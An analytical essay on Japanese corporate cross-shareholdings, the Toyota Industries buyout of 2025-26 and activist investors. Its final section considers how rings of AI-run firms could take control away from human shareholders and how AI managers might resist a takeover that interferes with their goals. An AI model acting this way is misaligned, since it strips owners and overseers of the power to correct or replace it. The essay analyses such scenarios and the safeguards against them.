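Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *The Fable of the Keiretsu*, reject the premise of the usual story, arguing that the groups never had any economic substance. In their account, Marxists looking for domination by "monopoly capital" invented the keiretsu, and Western scholars who wanted examples of distinctively Japanese behaviour took up the idea. By the 1990s economists routinely included keiretsu membership in their statistical studies.

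Much of the evidence concerns the membership lists those studies relied on. Miwa and Ramseyer (2000) examined the most widely used list, which a small research institute had published since 1960, and concluded that it simply sorted companies by their largest lender. Other lists used lunch meetings among company presidents as a starting point.

In a working paper with the same title, Miwa and Ramseyer (2001) add that cross-shareholdings were trivial under every definition, even when the groups were supposedly strongest. They also argue that some of the statistical results depended on badly specified equations, some on a few extreme companies and some on the choice of list. They say the only reliable findings came from the way the lists had selected companies. For example, if a list is made up of companies that borrow heavily from one bank, a study based on it will find that group members borrow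 heavily.

Yafeh, who takes a middle position, confirms some of this. The lists have the same core members but differ on where a group ends. About 10 percent of listed manufacturers belong to the presidents' clubs, but under broader definitions 40 to 50 percent belong to a group. Trade within the horizontal groups also looks modest. By one estimate, a member makes about 2 percent of its sales to the rest of its group and a little over 6 percent more through the group's trading company, though another estimate is 20 percent.

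Yafeh finds reasonable support for only one function of the groups, risk sharing among members. The profit rates of presidents' club members varied less from year to year than those of other companies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 compared with 2.9.

Cross-shareholdings were trivial individually but not in total. In the Sumitomo group, stakes averaging 1.5 percent added up to 29 percent of the average member's shares. This fits Morck and Nakamura's view that many companies each took a small piece of one defensive block.

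In *Japan's Network Economy* (2004), James Lincoln and Michael Gerlach mapped the loans, shareholdings, trade and shared directors that linked large companies. They found clusters that broadly matched the keiretsu, though the ties weakened over time.

In *Network analysis of Japanese global business* (2017), Bassino, Jensen and Morini tested the fable argument without relying on lists based on lending. They used a 2005 survey of about 20,000 Japanese subsidiaries abroad and linked two Japanese companies if both had invested in the same manufacturing subsidiary. They sorted the companies into clusters using these links alone and compared the clusters with the six horizontal groups. A company counted as a group member if its president attended the group's presidents' club or if club members owned an especially large part of its shares.

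The clusters resembled the groups closely enough for Bassino and colleagues to reject Miwa and Ramseyer's claim. The result held worldwide, and in China and Southeast Asia separately, but not in the car industry. Companies in the same group evidently preferred to invest together, at a time when many observers thought the groups were fading. That makes it hard to dismiss the groups as an academic invention, but it doesn't establish that two companies with a joint factory in Thailand would refuse to sell each other's shares to a raider.

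Even if Miwa and Ramseyer were right, managers could have been well protected, since most of the shares that companies considered safe in the 1993 survey were one-way holdings. An insurer could refuse to sell its shares in a company because it wanted that company's premiums, whether or not the two belonged to the same group. Their argument weakens the idea that groups commanded their members' loyalty, but it does much less to weaken the idea that many shareholders had their own reasons to be loyal.

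An earlier paper by Ramseyer raises a more direct doubt about that loyalty. It reports that keiretsu banks sometimes seemed to profit from inside information when they traded their borrowers' shares, so these banks were not keeping all the shares they held. Still, selling some shares on the market is a much smaller breach of loyalty than selling a block to a raider.

### Did protected managers choose a quiet life?

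If friendly shareholdings protected managers, companies with more of these shareholdings should have behaved differently. In 1935 the economist John Hicks suggested that managers of a monopoly, safe from competitors, might prefer a quiet life to higher profits. Ikeda and colleagues apply the same idea to managers who are safe from their shareholders. Such managers might put off closing a failing division or avoid a large investment that would require a lot of work.

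Protection could instead make a manager bolder, because one who could lose his job over a single unlucky project may avoid risk. Ikeda and colleagues call this the career concern hypothesis. Comparing companies with large and small friendly holdings can test both this prediction and the opposite one.

In a seminar presentation of the research, *Enjoying The Quiet Life*, Inoue, Ikeda and Watanabe (2018) described a sample of 24,506 company-years, drawn from companies in the main section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2004 to 2014. Their first measure of protection was the portion of a company's shares in reciprocal holdings, counting stakes above 1 percent, which averaged 7.9 percent. The second was the portion held by other stable shareholders, which averaged 27.1 percent.

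Companies with more reciprocal holdings spent less relative to their assets on equipment, acquisitions and research. They were also less likely to sell a subsidiary or leave a line of business, and their profits varied less. One-way stable holdings had similar but statistically weaker effects. The pattern fits the quiet life hypothesis and contradicts the career concern hypothesis.

The differences were fairly small. In the simplest calculation, a company with 10 percentage points more in reciprocal holdings spent 0.16 percent of its assets less on equipment each year, against an average of 4.2 percent. Inoue and colleagues also matched companies in the top third for reciprocal holdings with otherwise similar companies from the other two-thirds.

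| Yearly spending, % of assets | Top third for reciprocal holdings | Similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and buildings | 3.80 | 3.93 |
| Acquisitions | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Research and development | 1.81 | 2.14 |

The total gap is a little over half a percent of assets. Research spending accounts for most of it, and the difference in average spending on acquisitions is only borderline statistically significant.

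None of this establishes that the shareholdings made managers cautious. Reciprocal holdings hardly changed from year to year (the median change was zero), so Inoue and colleagues had to compare different companies and could learn little from following one company as its protection rose or fell. They controlled for size, debt, profitability, industry and several other things, but a cautious company may keep both its old shareholdings and its old factories for reasons that don't appear in its accounts.

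They tried to avoid this problem by using a company's age to predict its reciprocal holdings, since most of these date from the last century. The method works only if age affects investment solely through the shareholdings. That is doubtful, since an old company may invest less simply because its products are mature. The results are another reason for doubt, because the estimated effect on equipment spending is almost ten times as large as in the simplest calculation, and the effect on acquisitions is no longer statistically significant.

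American research makes the effect of protection easier to isolate, because state laws against takeovers protect cautious and bold companies alike. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied what happened after individual states passed such laws. Companies with headquarters in those states built fewer plants, closed fewer plants and paid higher wages, and their performance got worse. However, the managers of these companies got their protection from the law, not from friendly shareholders.

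Konari Uchida (2018) suggested a Japanese equivalent in *Enjoying the Quiet Life*, his comments on the research at the same seminar. Researchers could look at what companies did after the government limited how many shares banks could own, which changed some holdings for reasons outside the companies' control. He also proposed a different explanation for the results, in which the shareholdings and the companies' caution had a common cause. After the banking crisis of the 1990s, companies could no longer rely on a main bank to rescue them. Those that most valued long business relationships and promotion from within may have kept their cross-shareholdings to avoid a takeover, and borrowed and invested less to avoid bankruptcy.

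Inoue and colleagues found that the link between reciprocal holdings and low investment was weaker where institutional investors owned more of the company. On their figures, other things equal, the link with equipment spending disappears when institutions own about a quarter of the shares. They attribute this to better monitoring. But Uchida asked why the calculation left out institutional ownership as a separate influence on investment. Without it, the result could partly reflect institutions' preference for companies that were already investing heavily.

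Uchida's most interesting objection comes from the late 1980s, when cross-shareholdings were near their peak. Sony bought Columbia Pictures, Matsushita bought the film company MCA, and Mitsubishi Estate, which had acquired its first stable shareholders through the Yowa rescue, bought Rockefeller Center. Managers with plenty of cash and no fear of their shareholders evidently sometimes chose American acquisitions over a quiet life.

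## The Toyota Industries buyout of 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 companies in the Toyota group won control of Toyota Industries in a buyout worth about ¥5.9 trillion. Toyota Industries makes forklifts, looms and car parts, and the rest of the group grew out of it. The deal ended the company's cross-shareholdings with four other group companies and removed all of its outside shareholders.

### Who owned what

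Toyota Industries and Toyota Motor held large stakes in each other. Toyota Industries also had cross-shareholdings with the parts makers Denso and Aisin and with the group's trading company, Toyota Tsusho. Toyota Fudosan, an unlisted property company owned by group companies, was another shareholder in Toyota Industries.

| Shareholder | Company | Stake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Motor | Toyota Industries | 24.66 |
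| Toyota Tsusho | Toyota Industries | about 5.1 |
| Toyota Fudosan, Denso, Aisin and other group companies together | Toyota Industries | roughly 9 to 18 |
| Toyota Industries | Toyota Motor | 9.15 |
| Toyota Industries | Aisin | 3.21 |

The figures for Toyota Industries' and Toyota Motor's stakes in each other come from Toyota's *Notice Concerning Tender Offer for Own Shares and Repurchase of Shares* (2026), and the figure for Aisin's stake comes from Aisin's *Notice Concerning Share Repurchase and Tender Offer for Own Shares* (2026). Toyota Tsusho expected to receive ¥287.5 billion for its shares at ¥18,800 each, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Tender Offer Application and Expected Recognition of Special Profit* (2026). That implies a stake of about 5.1 percent in Toyota Industries. The range for the other companies is wide because estimates of the group's total stake differ.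 Just Auto puts it at 39 percent or more, and Bloomberg Law's *Elliott Stands a Chance at Foiling Controversial Toyota Deal* (2026) puts it at about 48 percent.

Toyota Motor owned just under a quarter of Toyota Industries. If it had owned more than that, Toyota Industries would have lost its votes in Toyota Motor under the 1981 rule on reciprocal holdings.

In April 2025 Toyota Industries' market value was less than the value of its shares in other Toyota companies, as the fund manager GMO pointed out in its *Update on Toyota Industries Corporation* (2025). Buyers were in effect getting the world's largest forklift business for nothing. Debts and the tax due on any sale of the shares explain part of the discount, but GMO, which had owned the stock for more than 14 years, mainly blamed the company's "vassal status" within the group.

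### An offer below the market price

In December 2024, Toyota Motor sent Toyota Industries a letter about taking it private. News of the talks leaked in April 2025 and Toyota Industries' shares rose to a record. On 3 June the group announced an offer of ¥16,300 a share, which TopAuto calculates was 11.4 percent below the last closing price.

The offer was about 23 percent above the price before the leak. The average premium in similar Japanese deals was 44 percent, according to iTiger's *Investors call for greater disclosure in Toyota's buyout of group company*. In August about two dozen asset managers, including Schroders and AllianceBernstein, wrote a letter complaining about an "opaque" valuation and poor protection for minority shareholders. Dolan and Shiraki of Reuters reported on the letter when it became public in October. Toyota told Reuters that independent companies had negotiated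 the terms in good faith.

The offer did not open until 15 January 2026, partly because the group had to wait for regulators. By then the price was ¥18,800 a share. The American activist fund Elliott, which owned 6.7 percent, refused to sell. In an open letter, Elliott (2026) valued the company at ¥26,134 a share, about two-thirds of which came from Toyota Industries' stakes in listed companies.

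Elliott also criticized the negotiations. On 9 January the Toyota Industries side had rejected ¥18,600 as far too low and asked for a large increase. On 13 January Toyota Motor's shares rose by 7.5 percent, which by Elliott's calculation helped add about ¥1,000 to the value of each Toyota Industries share. The next day the board accepted ¥18,800.

Aisin's account of the talks partly supports both sides. Toyota Fudosan wanted Aisin to buy back the 3.21 percent of its shares that Toyota Industries owned, for no more than ¥1,791 a share. When Aisin's share price rose well above that, Toyota Fudosan asked Aisin to raise the limit. Aisin replied that Toyota Fudosan should first consider paying more for Toyota Industries, in which Aisin held shares. Toyota Industries would not sell at ¥1,791 because it could get more on the stock market. The companies did bargain over price, but Toyota Fudosan,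 which was buying Toyota Industries, also carried the messages between Toyota Industries and Aisin.

### Which shareholders counted as the minority

When a controlling group buys out a company, the group's own votes are weak evidence that the price is fair. Japan's guidelines on such deals therefore encourage a majority-of-the-minority condition, under which the offer fails unless most of the shareholders with no interest in the buyer accept it.

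The Toyota offer needed at least 42.01 percent of the shares to succeed. Toyota Motor had agreed not to sell until later, so its 24.66 percent did not count towards the minimum. The two figures add up to 66.67 percent, the two-thirds majority required to force out the remaining shareholders.

Toyota Industries maintained that 42.01 percent was also a majority of the minority. Without Toyota Motor's stake, 75.34 percent of the shares remained, and 42.01 is more than half of that. But this calculation counts the shares held by Denso, Aisin, Toyota Tsusho and even Toyota Fudosan itself as part of the minority. The company justified this by saying that the group companies had not signed binding agreements to sell.

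Elliott called this disingenuous. It said Toyota Industries had turned down a binding offer from a third party for its stake in one of these supposedly independent companies, on the grounds that a sale would jeopardise the buyout. By Elliott's count, the buyout could succeed with the support of only 42 percent of the shareholders outside the group.

The result depends on how much the group owned. The table assumes that every group company except Toyota Motor had offered its shares by 2 March. The total on that date was 31.23 percent, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Changes to the Tender Offer Conditions for Toyota Industries Corporation* (2026).

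| Portion of shares outside the group | If the group owned 39% | If the group owned 48% |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the offer to succeed | 45% | 36% |
| Offered by 2 March 2026 | 28% | 15% |
| Offered by the end | 81% | 77% |

Elliott was right that the condition fell short of a real majority. A condition that excluded the whole group would have required between 45 and 49 percent of all the shares instead of 42, so including the friendly shareholders lowered the threshold for their own group's bid, though only by a few percentage points.

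### Why Toyota paid more

The offer was still well short of its minimum when Toyota Fudosan first extended the deadline. On 2 March the group raised the price to ¥20,600 a share, and Elliott agreed to sell. *Toyota's Tender Offer for Toyota Industries Ends in Success* reports that shareholders had tendered 63.60 percent of the shares by the time the offer closed later that month.

Elliott had much more success with 6.7 percent of Toyota Industries than Pickens had with 26.4 percent of Koito, where Toyota was the largest friendly shareholder. Koito's managers needed only a majority of the votes to defeat him, and friendly shareholders already held one. At Toyota Industries, the group wanted to change the company's ownership, which required two-thirds of the votes. Its friendly block could keep out a raider but was too small to complete the buyout, so the group had to buy shares from investors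 who cared about the price.

Elliott still could not have stopped the deal alone. Holders of just over a third of the shares had to refuse in order to block it, so Elliott needed holders of about another 27 percent to join it. Bloomberg Law noted that many of the largest minority shareholders had close ties to the group. Enough of the others held out that the deal could have been blocked.

The final price was 26 percent higher than the first, an increase of about ¥700 billion for the roughly 160 million shares outside the group. However, the value of Toyota Industries' own shareholdings had also risen. By Elliott's estimates, the company was worth ¥20,696 a share in June 2025 and ¥26,134 in January 2026. The first and final offers were each 79 percent of the corresponding estimate. Elliott (2026) called the new terms an "improved outcome". They gave shareholders the benefit of the rise in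 the market but did not narrow the discount Elliott had complained about.

The high acceptance at the end also does not prove that shareholders thought the price was fair. Once Elliott had agreed to sell, the offer was likely to succeed, and shareholders who refused could expect to be forced to sell a few months later, with little to gain from the delay.

### How the cross-shareholdings disappeared

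After the offer, the bidder, a new company under Toyota Fudosan, owned 63.6 percent of Toyota Industries, and Toyota Motor owned 24.7 percent. To remove the other shareholders, Toyota Industries merged every 74,100,604 of its shares into one on 3 June 2026. Toyota Motor owned exactly that many, so it was left with one share, and the bidder had enough for two. Every other shareholder was left with a fraction of a share and received cash for it.

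Toyota Industries then bought back Toyota Motor's stake. Toyota Motor recorded a ¥1.2 trillion profit on the sale in its own accounts, according to Toyota's *Notice Concerning Recording of Gains on Sale of Shares of Subsidiaries* (2026). Toyota Motor had bought back the 9.15 percent of its own shares that Toyota Industries held. This was roughly the reverse of what Chujitsuya and Inageya tried in 1989. Much of the money went from one company to the other and back, and the votes each had held in the other ceased to exist.

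Under the old ban on buybacks, each of them would have had to find another friendly company to take the shares.

### Untangled, or out of reach?

On one reading, investors and regulators pushed Japan's most important company group to give up a central part of its cross-shareholdings. The group had been reviewing its shareholdings since fiscal 2023, when officials were pressing companies to justify them. DealStreetAsia's *Toyota says deal to take key supplier private delayed* called the deal a landmark unwinding.

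The best evidence for this reading is Toyota Motor's share buyback. Shares that a company has bought back carry no votes, so the buyback eliminated 9.15 percent of Toyota Motor's votes, all of which friendly shareholders had held. An outside shareholder who had 5 percent of the votes before the buyback now has 5.5 percent without having bought any shares. If friendly shareholders had held 40 percent before the buyback, they would hold 34 percent after it.

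On the other reading, the group put Toyota Industries beyond the reach of outside shareholders. MLex's *Toyota Industries tender offer by Toyota Group completed* (2026) notes that control passed to Toyota Fudosan, which is unlisted and owned by other Toyota companies. Its chairman, Akio Toyoda, is a member of the founding family and also chairs Toyota Motor.

The financing supports this second reading. Toyota (2025) set out who would invest in the new holding company.

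| Investor | Planned investment | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota Motor | about ¥700 billion | none |
| Toyota Fudosan | about ¥180 billion | yes |
| Akio Toyoda | ¥1 billion | yes |

Toyota Motor was to provide almost four-fifths of this money in return for non-voting preferred shares that could never be converted into ordinary shares. The companies later changed some of the terms, but the shares remained non-voting. Toyota Motor's outside shareholders therefore have a large indirect investment in Toyota Industries, but their company has no vote there. Toyota Motor acknowledged that Toyoda had a potential conflict of interest. At the company's request, a committee of three outside officers reviewed the deal and approved it.

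Toyota Industries had to sell its 9.15 percent stake in Toyota Motor as part of the deal, so Toyoda and Toyota Fudosan gained control of a forklift and parts maker but not of those shares. Transport Topics' *Toyota Group to Privatize Toyota Industries for $33 Billion* quotes a critic who objected that the wider group was helping its chairman's main vehicle take control of Toyota stock. The required sale weakens that objection.

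Both readings are correct, because the buyout cost managers at Toyota Motor some of their protection and left Toyota Industries with no outside shareholders for its managers to be protected from. Elliott had accused Toyota Industries of tying up nearly ¥1 trillion in a car-parts business that earned very little and mainly served Toyota Motor. Pickens had made much the same complaint about Koito's lamps. If Elliott's accusation is true, nobody outside the group can now vote to change the arrangement.

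Going private is still fairer to outside shareholders in one respect than cross-shareholding, which left them invested in companies they could not influence. In the buyout, Toyota Industries' outside shareholders lost their influence but were paid for their shares, so their remaining complaint is about the price. This does not help Toyota Motor's shareholders, who are still invested.

### A system that had already shrunk

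By 2025, Toyota Industries was unusual in how much of its stock its own group held. The Toyota group owned 39 to 48 percent, not counting any shares held by friendly banks or insurers. Across the Japanese market, the portion held by all stable shareholders had halved between 1985 and 2006, to about a third.

Japanese companies and banks began selling their friendly shareholdings in the 1990s because returns were poor and banks were weak, and regulation then led them to sell more. In 2001, new accounting rules made companies report these holdings at market value, so every fall in the market reduced their reported capital. A law passed the same year limited a bank's shareholdings to the size of its core capital, which forced the largest banks to sell.

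Later reforms put pressure on companies that could afford to keep their holdings. In a government-backed report in 2014, a panel led by the accounting professor Kunio Ito urged companies to earn at least 8 percent on their shareholders' capital. Suppose a company has capital of ¥100 billion, with ¥70 billion in a business that earns 10 percent and ¥30 billion in partners' shares that pay 2 percent. It earns ¥7.6 billion, or 7.6 percent, and misses the target. If it sells the shares and returns the money to shareholders, it earns ¥7 billion on ¥70 billion, or 10 percent.

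A 2018 revision to Japan's Corporate Governance Code, which companies must follow or explain why they do not, challenged cross-shareholdings more directly. Companies were to review each holding every year and disclose the results. They were also not to discourage a shareholder from selling by hinting that they might take their business elsewhere. That threat was one of the main things that made the unwritten promise between friendly companies believable. The rule against hints is hard to enforce, but a bank or insurer that wants to sell can use it as a good excuse.

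Ito now thinks the base of stable shareholders is gradually breaking up. He gives the example of the sportswear company Asics, which announced it would cut its holdings in business partners to zero (Wu 吳, 2026, *日本企業治理邁入第二階段*).

### The argument over activists

In the first ten months of 2026, activists bought or added to large stakes in Japanese companies more than 600 times, according to Nikkei figures in Wu (吳, 2026), *維權股東鎖定日本企業*. That already exceeded the full-year record, set in 2025, in a count that began in 2015. Many of the targets trade for less than the book value of their assets, as Toyota Industries did.

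Under an early draft of the 2026 revision of the Governance Code, boards were to keep checking whether they were using their "cash and deposits" well. Companies feared that activists would quote the phrase against them and asked for its removal. The drafters kept the words but made them less prominent by placing them in a longer list of financial and physical assets, as Wu (吳, 2026) describes in *日本公司治理規範將改版*.

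The ruling Liberal Democratic Party sided with the companies. In July it was preparing to call for stronger enforcement against activists suspected of breaking the rules on disclosing their stakes, according to *Japan’s ruling party plans tighter oversight of disclosures by activist investors* (Yamazaki and Uranaka, 2026). In a later interview with Tajima, *｢濫用的アクティビズム｣は中長期的展望なく是正が必要* (田島, 2026), the head of a party project team argued that "abusive activism" lacked a long-term outlook and needed correcting. He described Japan's basic problem as a shortage of productive capacity and competitiveness.

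An economy ministry official complained more specifically to Tajima (田島, 2026), in *投資ファンドに逆風！*, that companies had become preoccupied with buybacks and other payments to shareholders, and that some were even borrowing to make them. This is a fair worry about a company that gives up good investments to pay for a buyback, but a weaker argument for protecting managers in general, since the better-protected companies in Inoue and colleagues' sample invested slightly less than others. Enforcing the disclosure rules is also a much smaller step than restoring the old protection, because an activist who reports a stake on time can still vote it.

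Other officials have been trying to strengthen the position of minority shareholders. A study group at JPX, which owns the Tokyo Stock Exchange, discussed making companies with a majority shareholder disclose how they respond when minority shareholders vote against them. Toyota Industries had no single majority shareholder, so such a rule might not have covered it.

### Looking for new friends

Managers have fewer stable shareholders to call on, so they need other takeover defences. In *上場企業経営者が知っておくべき｢買収防衛策｣②*, Suzuki (鈴木, 2026) advises them to design defences that do not depend on friendly shareholders.

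Some companies may still look for new friendly shareholders. In July 2026 the telecoms company SoftBank and its payments affiliate PayPay were considering a stake in Seven & i, which runs the Seven-Eleven convenience stores, and a credit-card company in the Sumitomo Mitsui group was considering joining them. Japan Today's *SoftBank, PayPay mulling stake in convenience store operator Seven & i* put the investment at several hundred billion yen. At Seven & i's market value of ¥5.2 trillion, ¥300 billion would buy just under 6 percent of the company.

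The Canadian retailer Couche-Tard had dropped its bid for Seven & i about a year earlier, complaining that the company would not engage with it. No bidder was pursuing Seven & i in July, and the reported aim was to win more customers for phone and payment services, which limits the comparison with Hokuetsu and Mitsubishi that the timing suggests. But a shareholder with that aim could still become a stable one, even if nobody recruited it for that purpose.

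## What the Japanese case implies for AI-run firms that own each other

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make the management decisions, whoever its legal directors are. As of December 2026, no group of such firms appears to hold controlling stakes in one another. Any lesson from Japan is therefore a forecast, and some parts of that forecast have much better support than others.

### How far AI systems run businesses in 2026

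Existing AI-run businesses are small, and people can overrule the systems in charge. In November 2026 the San Francisco startup Skyfall launched Steve-001, a network of AI agents that runs three small digital businesses Skyfall had bought. According to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026), one business has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another earns about 3 percent less than when Skyfall bought it, and the third is too new to judge. Skyfall advertises the system as the world's first AI chief executive, but a human owner still sets the direction and makes the critical decisions.

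The company Andon Labs has put an AI system called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) reports that the employees seem content but the shop loses money.

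Neither system has nearly as much freedom as a Japanese company president had in 1980. But these are early experiments and a poor guide to how much authority larger companies will delegate to AI in ten years.

### A company that owns itself

Iwai starts from the fact that a company is, in law, both a person that can own things and a thing that others can own. Shareholders own the company, but the company owns its tools, so a shareholder who takes one home from the factory is stealing.

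If one investor holds most of a company's shares, the company is in practice only a thing that the investor controls. Iwai asks whether a company could instead become only a person, with no human owner in control. It would need to own a majority of its own shares, but many countries forbid that, and others generally cancel the votes on shares that a company buys back. His ring of twelve companies, each holding 5 percent of every other, avoids both obstacles.

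Earlier legal scholars called such a company "ownerless". In 1986, one of them, Meir Dan-Cohen, compared the corporation to "a machine endowed with artificial intelligence". Iwai replies that the company is its own owner and is as close to a free person as company law allows.

He adds that people would still run a self-owning company, even though it would have no human owners. A company can sign a contract or sell a factory only through human beings, and the law requires it to have directors, who appoint managers, who hire employees.

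Iwai wrote this in the 1990s, when only humans could manage companies. If AI systems made the decisions and the directors merely approved them, a self-owning company could have no human owners and, in practice, no human managers.

An AI-run firm with hardly any employees could have the same independence as a Japanese company without anyone inside it to benefit. In Iwai's account, a company with this independence exists mainly to survive and grow because its employees' skills took years to build and are worth little elsewhere. Keeping profits in the company preserves the value of those skills. *What is a Business Corporation?* (Iwai 2025) describes the independence that Japanese, German and French managers respect as that of an organisation made up of employees and managers. Japanese shareholders lost control to these people.

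### The inference

The argument from Japan to AI-run firms has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies can take control away from outside shareholders by owning stakes in one another, even if nobody has a controlling stake.
2. AI managers could keep the promise that held Japan's friendly blocks together, which was to keep the shares and vote them for one another's managers.
3. Lenders, colleagues and allied companies, which could still restrain a protected Japanese manager, might have less power over an AI manager.
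4. Human shareholders could therefore lose control of AI-run firms while keeping their claims on the profits.

Japan is good evidence for the effect of cross-shareholdings, although its groups seldom held outright majorities and relied on many shareholders whose stakes were not reciprocated. It is only indirect evidence about promises between AI managers, and its restraints on managers all depended on the managers being human.

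### The wider argument about losing economic control

This conclusion resembles part of a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that these institutions serve people fairly well largely because they depend on human work and thought. If AI systems become better and cheaper at both, companies that insist on close human oversight would lose business to companies that let AI make the decisions. Most people would also lose the wages that give them influence as consumers.

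In the milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", people might stay rich through investments or government payments while making fewer and fewer of the decisions about what the economy produces. Outside shareholders in a closed ring of companies would be in a similar position, since they would own a claim on the assets but lose every contested vote. In the more extreme outcome, on which there is no Japanese evidence, people would struggle to meet even their basic needs.

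Kulveit and colleagues do not use cross-shareholding in their argument. They say that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", citing a 2016 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, but they do not explain how this would work legally. Iwai's ring is one way it could happen. They do not claim that AI managers would plot against shareholders, because ordinary commercial incentives are enough for their argument. Because the argument is mainly theoretical, it does not make the inference from Japan more certain, though it does make it more worrying.

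Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force companies to delegate decisions to AI, but a block of friendly shareholders relieves managers of pressure from other shareholders. A protected human president could refuse to delegate and accept lower profits, as long as customers kept buying. Cross-shareholdings might therefore slow the change at first. Once AI systems were in charge, the same shareholdings would make the change harder to reverse, because nobody could buy the company to put people back in control.

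### How such a group could form

Japan's managers started with an unusual advantage, because the occupation had left their companies without controlling owners. Skyfall's businesses have an owner who holds the shares and watches closely. Their managers could gain similar independence only if the owner gave up control or lost it through carelessness.

Human shareholders would lose their majority of the votes most quickly through a swap of new shares. Suppose people own all 100 shares in each of twelve equally valuable companies. Each company issues about 122 new shares and divides them equally among the other eleven. Every company then owns 5 percent of every other, and the human shareholders are left with 45 percent of the votes in each. The companies spend almost no cash on the swap.

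Chujitsuya and Inageya attempted a smaller version of this in 1989, and the court stopped them because they could not show a good reason for it. AI managers could prepare the documents much faster than the two supermarkets did, but they would still need directors with the power to issue the shares. A shareholder who noticed in time could also go to court. Buying existing shares would avoid that legal risk but cost far more.

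Japanese companies also had official help and plenty of time. The Mitsubishi companies took almost twenty years to raise their combined holdings in one another from 10 to 26 percent.

It is hard to predict whether governments would be as tolerant of AI-run firms. *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) cites the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who points out that an algorithm in control of a company can use the company's legal rights, including its right to own property. That property could include shares in other companies. LoPucki thinks governments will find it "virtually impossible" to regulate such control, because American states compete to attract companies and a company can easily move.

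This argument is more convincing for small private companies with anonymous owners than for large listed ones, whose main shareholders have to identify themselves. However, Japan's reporting threshold is 5 percent, so fifty-two companies that each held 1 percent of every other could avoid reporting their stakes unless regulators treated them as acting together.

### Would AI managers keep the promise?

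In the earlier example, with benefits of 5 a year and a discount factor of 0.9, a trusted shareholder that looked ahead indefinitely refused any premium below 45. A president who will leave in four years, and who does not care what happens afterwards, counts only

5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) ≈ 15.5.

He would sell for about a third as much. An AI manager does not have to retire, so its promise might seem more dependable.

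The advantage is smaller than it looks. Japan's blocks of friendly shareholders lasted for decades even as company presidents changed, because a retiring president usually became chairman and his successor wanted the same protection. A company can also replace its AI system whenever a better one appears. If the new system does not take over the old one's commitments, an AI manager's promise might last less than four years.

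Luna's record is not encouraging either, because an AI manager has to remember an unwritten promise to keep it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote, and that someone had to remind it before the dismissal.

Skyfall's agents had trouble with even simple cooperation. During a website update, one agent assigned the job to another, which sent it back, and the two kept passing it back and forth. Stanciuc reports that the network later changed its own rules and now has a coordinating agent that settles such disagreements. This suggests that AI managers could improve a shaky agreement quickly. But both agents worked for the same owner, whereas managers of separate companies would sometimes gain by breaking their promises.

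Japanese managers kept their promises partly to protect their own jobs. An AI manager has no salary or career to lose, but it might still resist a takeover if a new owner would interfere with its goal. A system instructed to make the company grow could resist a bidder who plans to break the company up, while one instructed to get shareholders the best price would accept a good offer.

Trade could give AI-run firms another reason to support one another. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to deal with other automated companies because they can agree faster. Companies that rely on such partners would have much the same reason to hold shares in them as Japanese manufacturers and suppliers had to hold each other's.

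If all the companies used the same AI model, they might not need to promise each other their votes, because copies of one model with similar instructions would probably vote alike. The group would be free of outside shareholders' control but heavily dependent on the model's developer, which could change how the whole group behaved with a single update.

### What could still restrain an AI manager

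Iwai imagines a company that owns itself, has no debts and has no lasting ties to employees, suppliers or customers, to find out what ultimately restrains a corporation's managers. A contract could not restrain them, because they would be negotiating with themselves on the company's behalf. The only restraint left is their legal duty to act in the company's interest, which courts impose whether or not the managers agree.

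Real companies face other restraints, and AI management would affect some more than others. A bank's power over a borrower in trouble does not depend on who manages the borrower, so it would be as strong as it was in Japan. As in Japan, banks would have little power over a company with steady profits and no debts.

The loss of employees would matter more. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but Microsoft and OpenAI's staff forced his return within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses the episode to argue that people who don't control votes can also have power over an AI company. OpenAI could not easily replace its researchers, and it relied on Microsoft for money and supplies. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders" when they also have a large interest in future profits.

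An AI-run firm without employees would face no threat of staff leaving. But it would still need chips, cloud servers and probably someone else's AI model, so its suppliers could have as much power over it as Toyota had over Koito. They would use that power for their own benefit, which might conflict with the interests of the firm's shareholders.

The legal directors could replace an AI manager more easily than Mitsukoshi's board replaced Okada, because an AI manager has no old friends on the board and no reputation to defend. But the directors would owe their seats to the allied companies' votes, and if AI managers decided how those companies voted, a director who interfered could expect to lose the next election. Mitsukoshi's directors faced the same problem and waited at least three years. Directors who relied on the AI system for their information might take even longer to discover that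 something was wrong.

If one AI-run firm were badly managed, its allies could intervene, as the Mitsui group did at Mitsukoshi. But they might not if they all used the same model, because they could share the fault they were supposed to notice, as Japan's banks did around 1990.

Outside shareholders would keep the right to sue directors on the company's behalf, and the friendly block could not vote that right away. A director who had signed whatever the system proposed would be an obvious target for such a suit. But the value of this right depends on the courts. Iwai thinks Japanese judges were traditionally too lenient about directors' duties, with very unfortunate results for Japanese companies.

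### Instructions and bans

The simplest safeguard would be to instruct AI managers to serve outside shareholders, but a friendly block that elects the board can also change that instruction. An AI manager that followed it would sell its company's shares in an ally when a bidder offered enough, and a few such sales could break up the block.

The founders could write the instructions into the company's articles, which usually can be changed only with two-thirds of the votes cast. In Iwai's ring of twelve, the members hold 55 percent of the votes. If they all voted for a change, outside shareholders could block it only if the owners of more than about 61 percent of the outside shares voted against it. The protection would therefore depend on small shareholders voting, which many have never done.

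Governments could restrict the shareholdings instead. Kulveit and colleagues list limits on AI ownership of assets as one possible measure, but they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because companies would have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it cost them, and countries would have to act together. They also suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, which would at least help regulators find AI-run companies.

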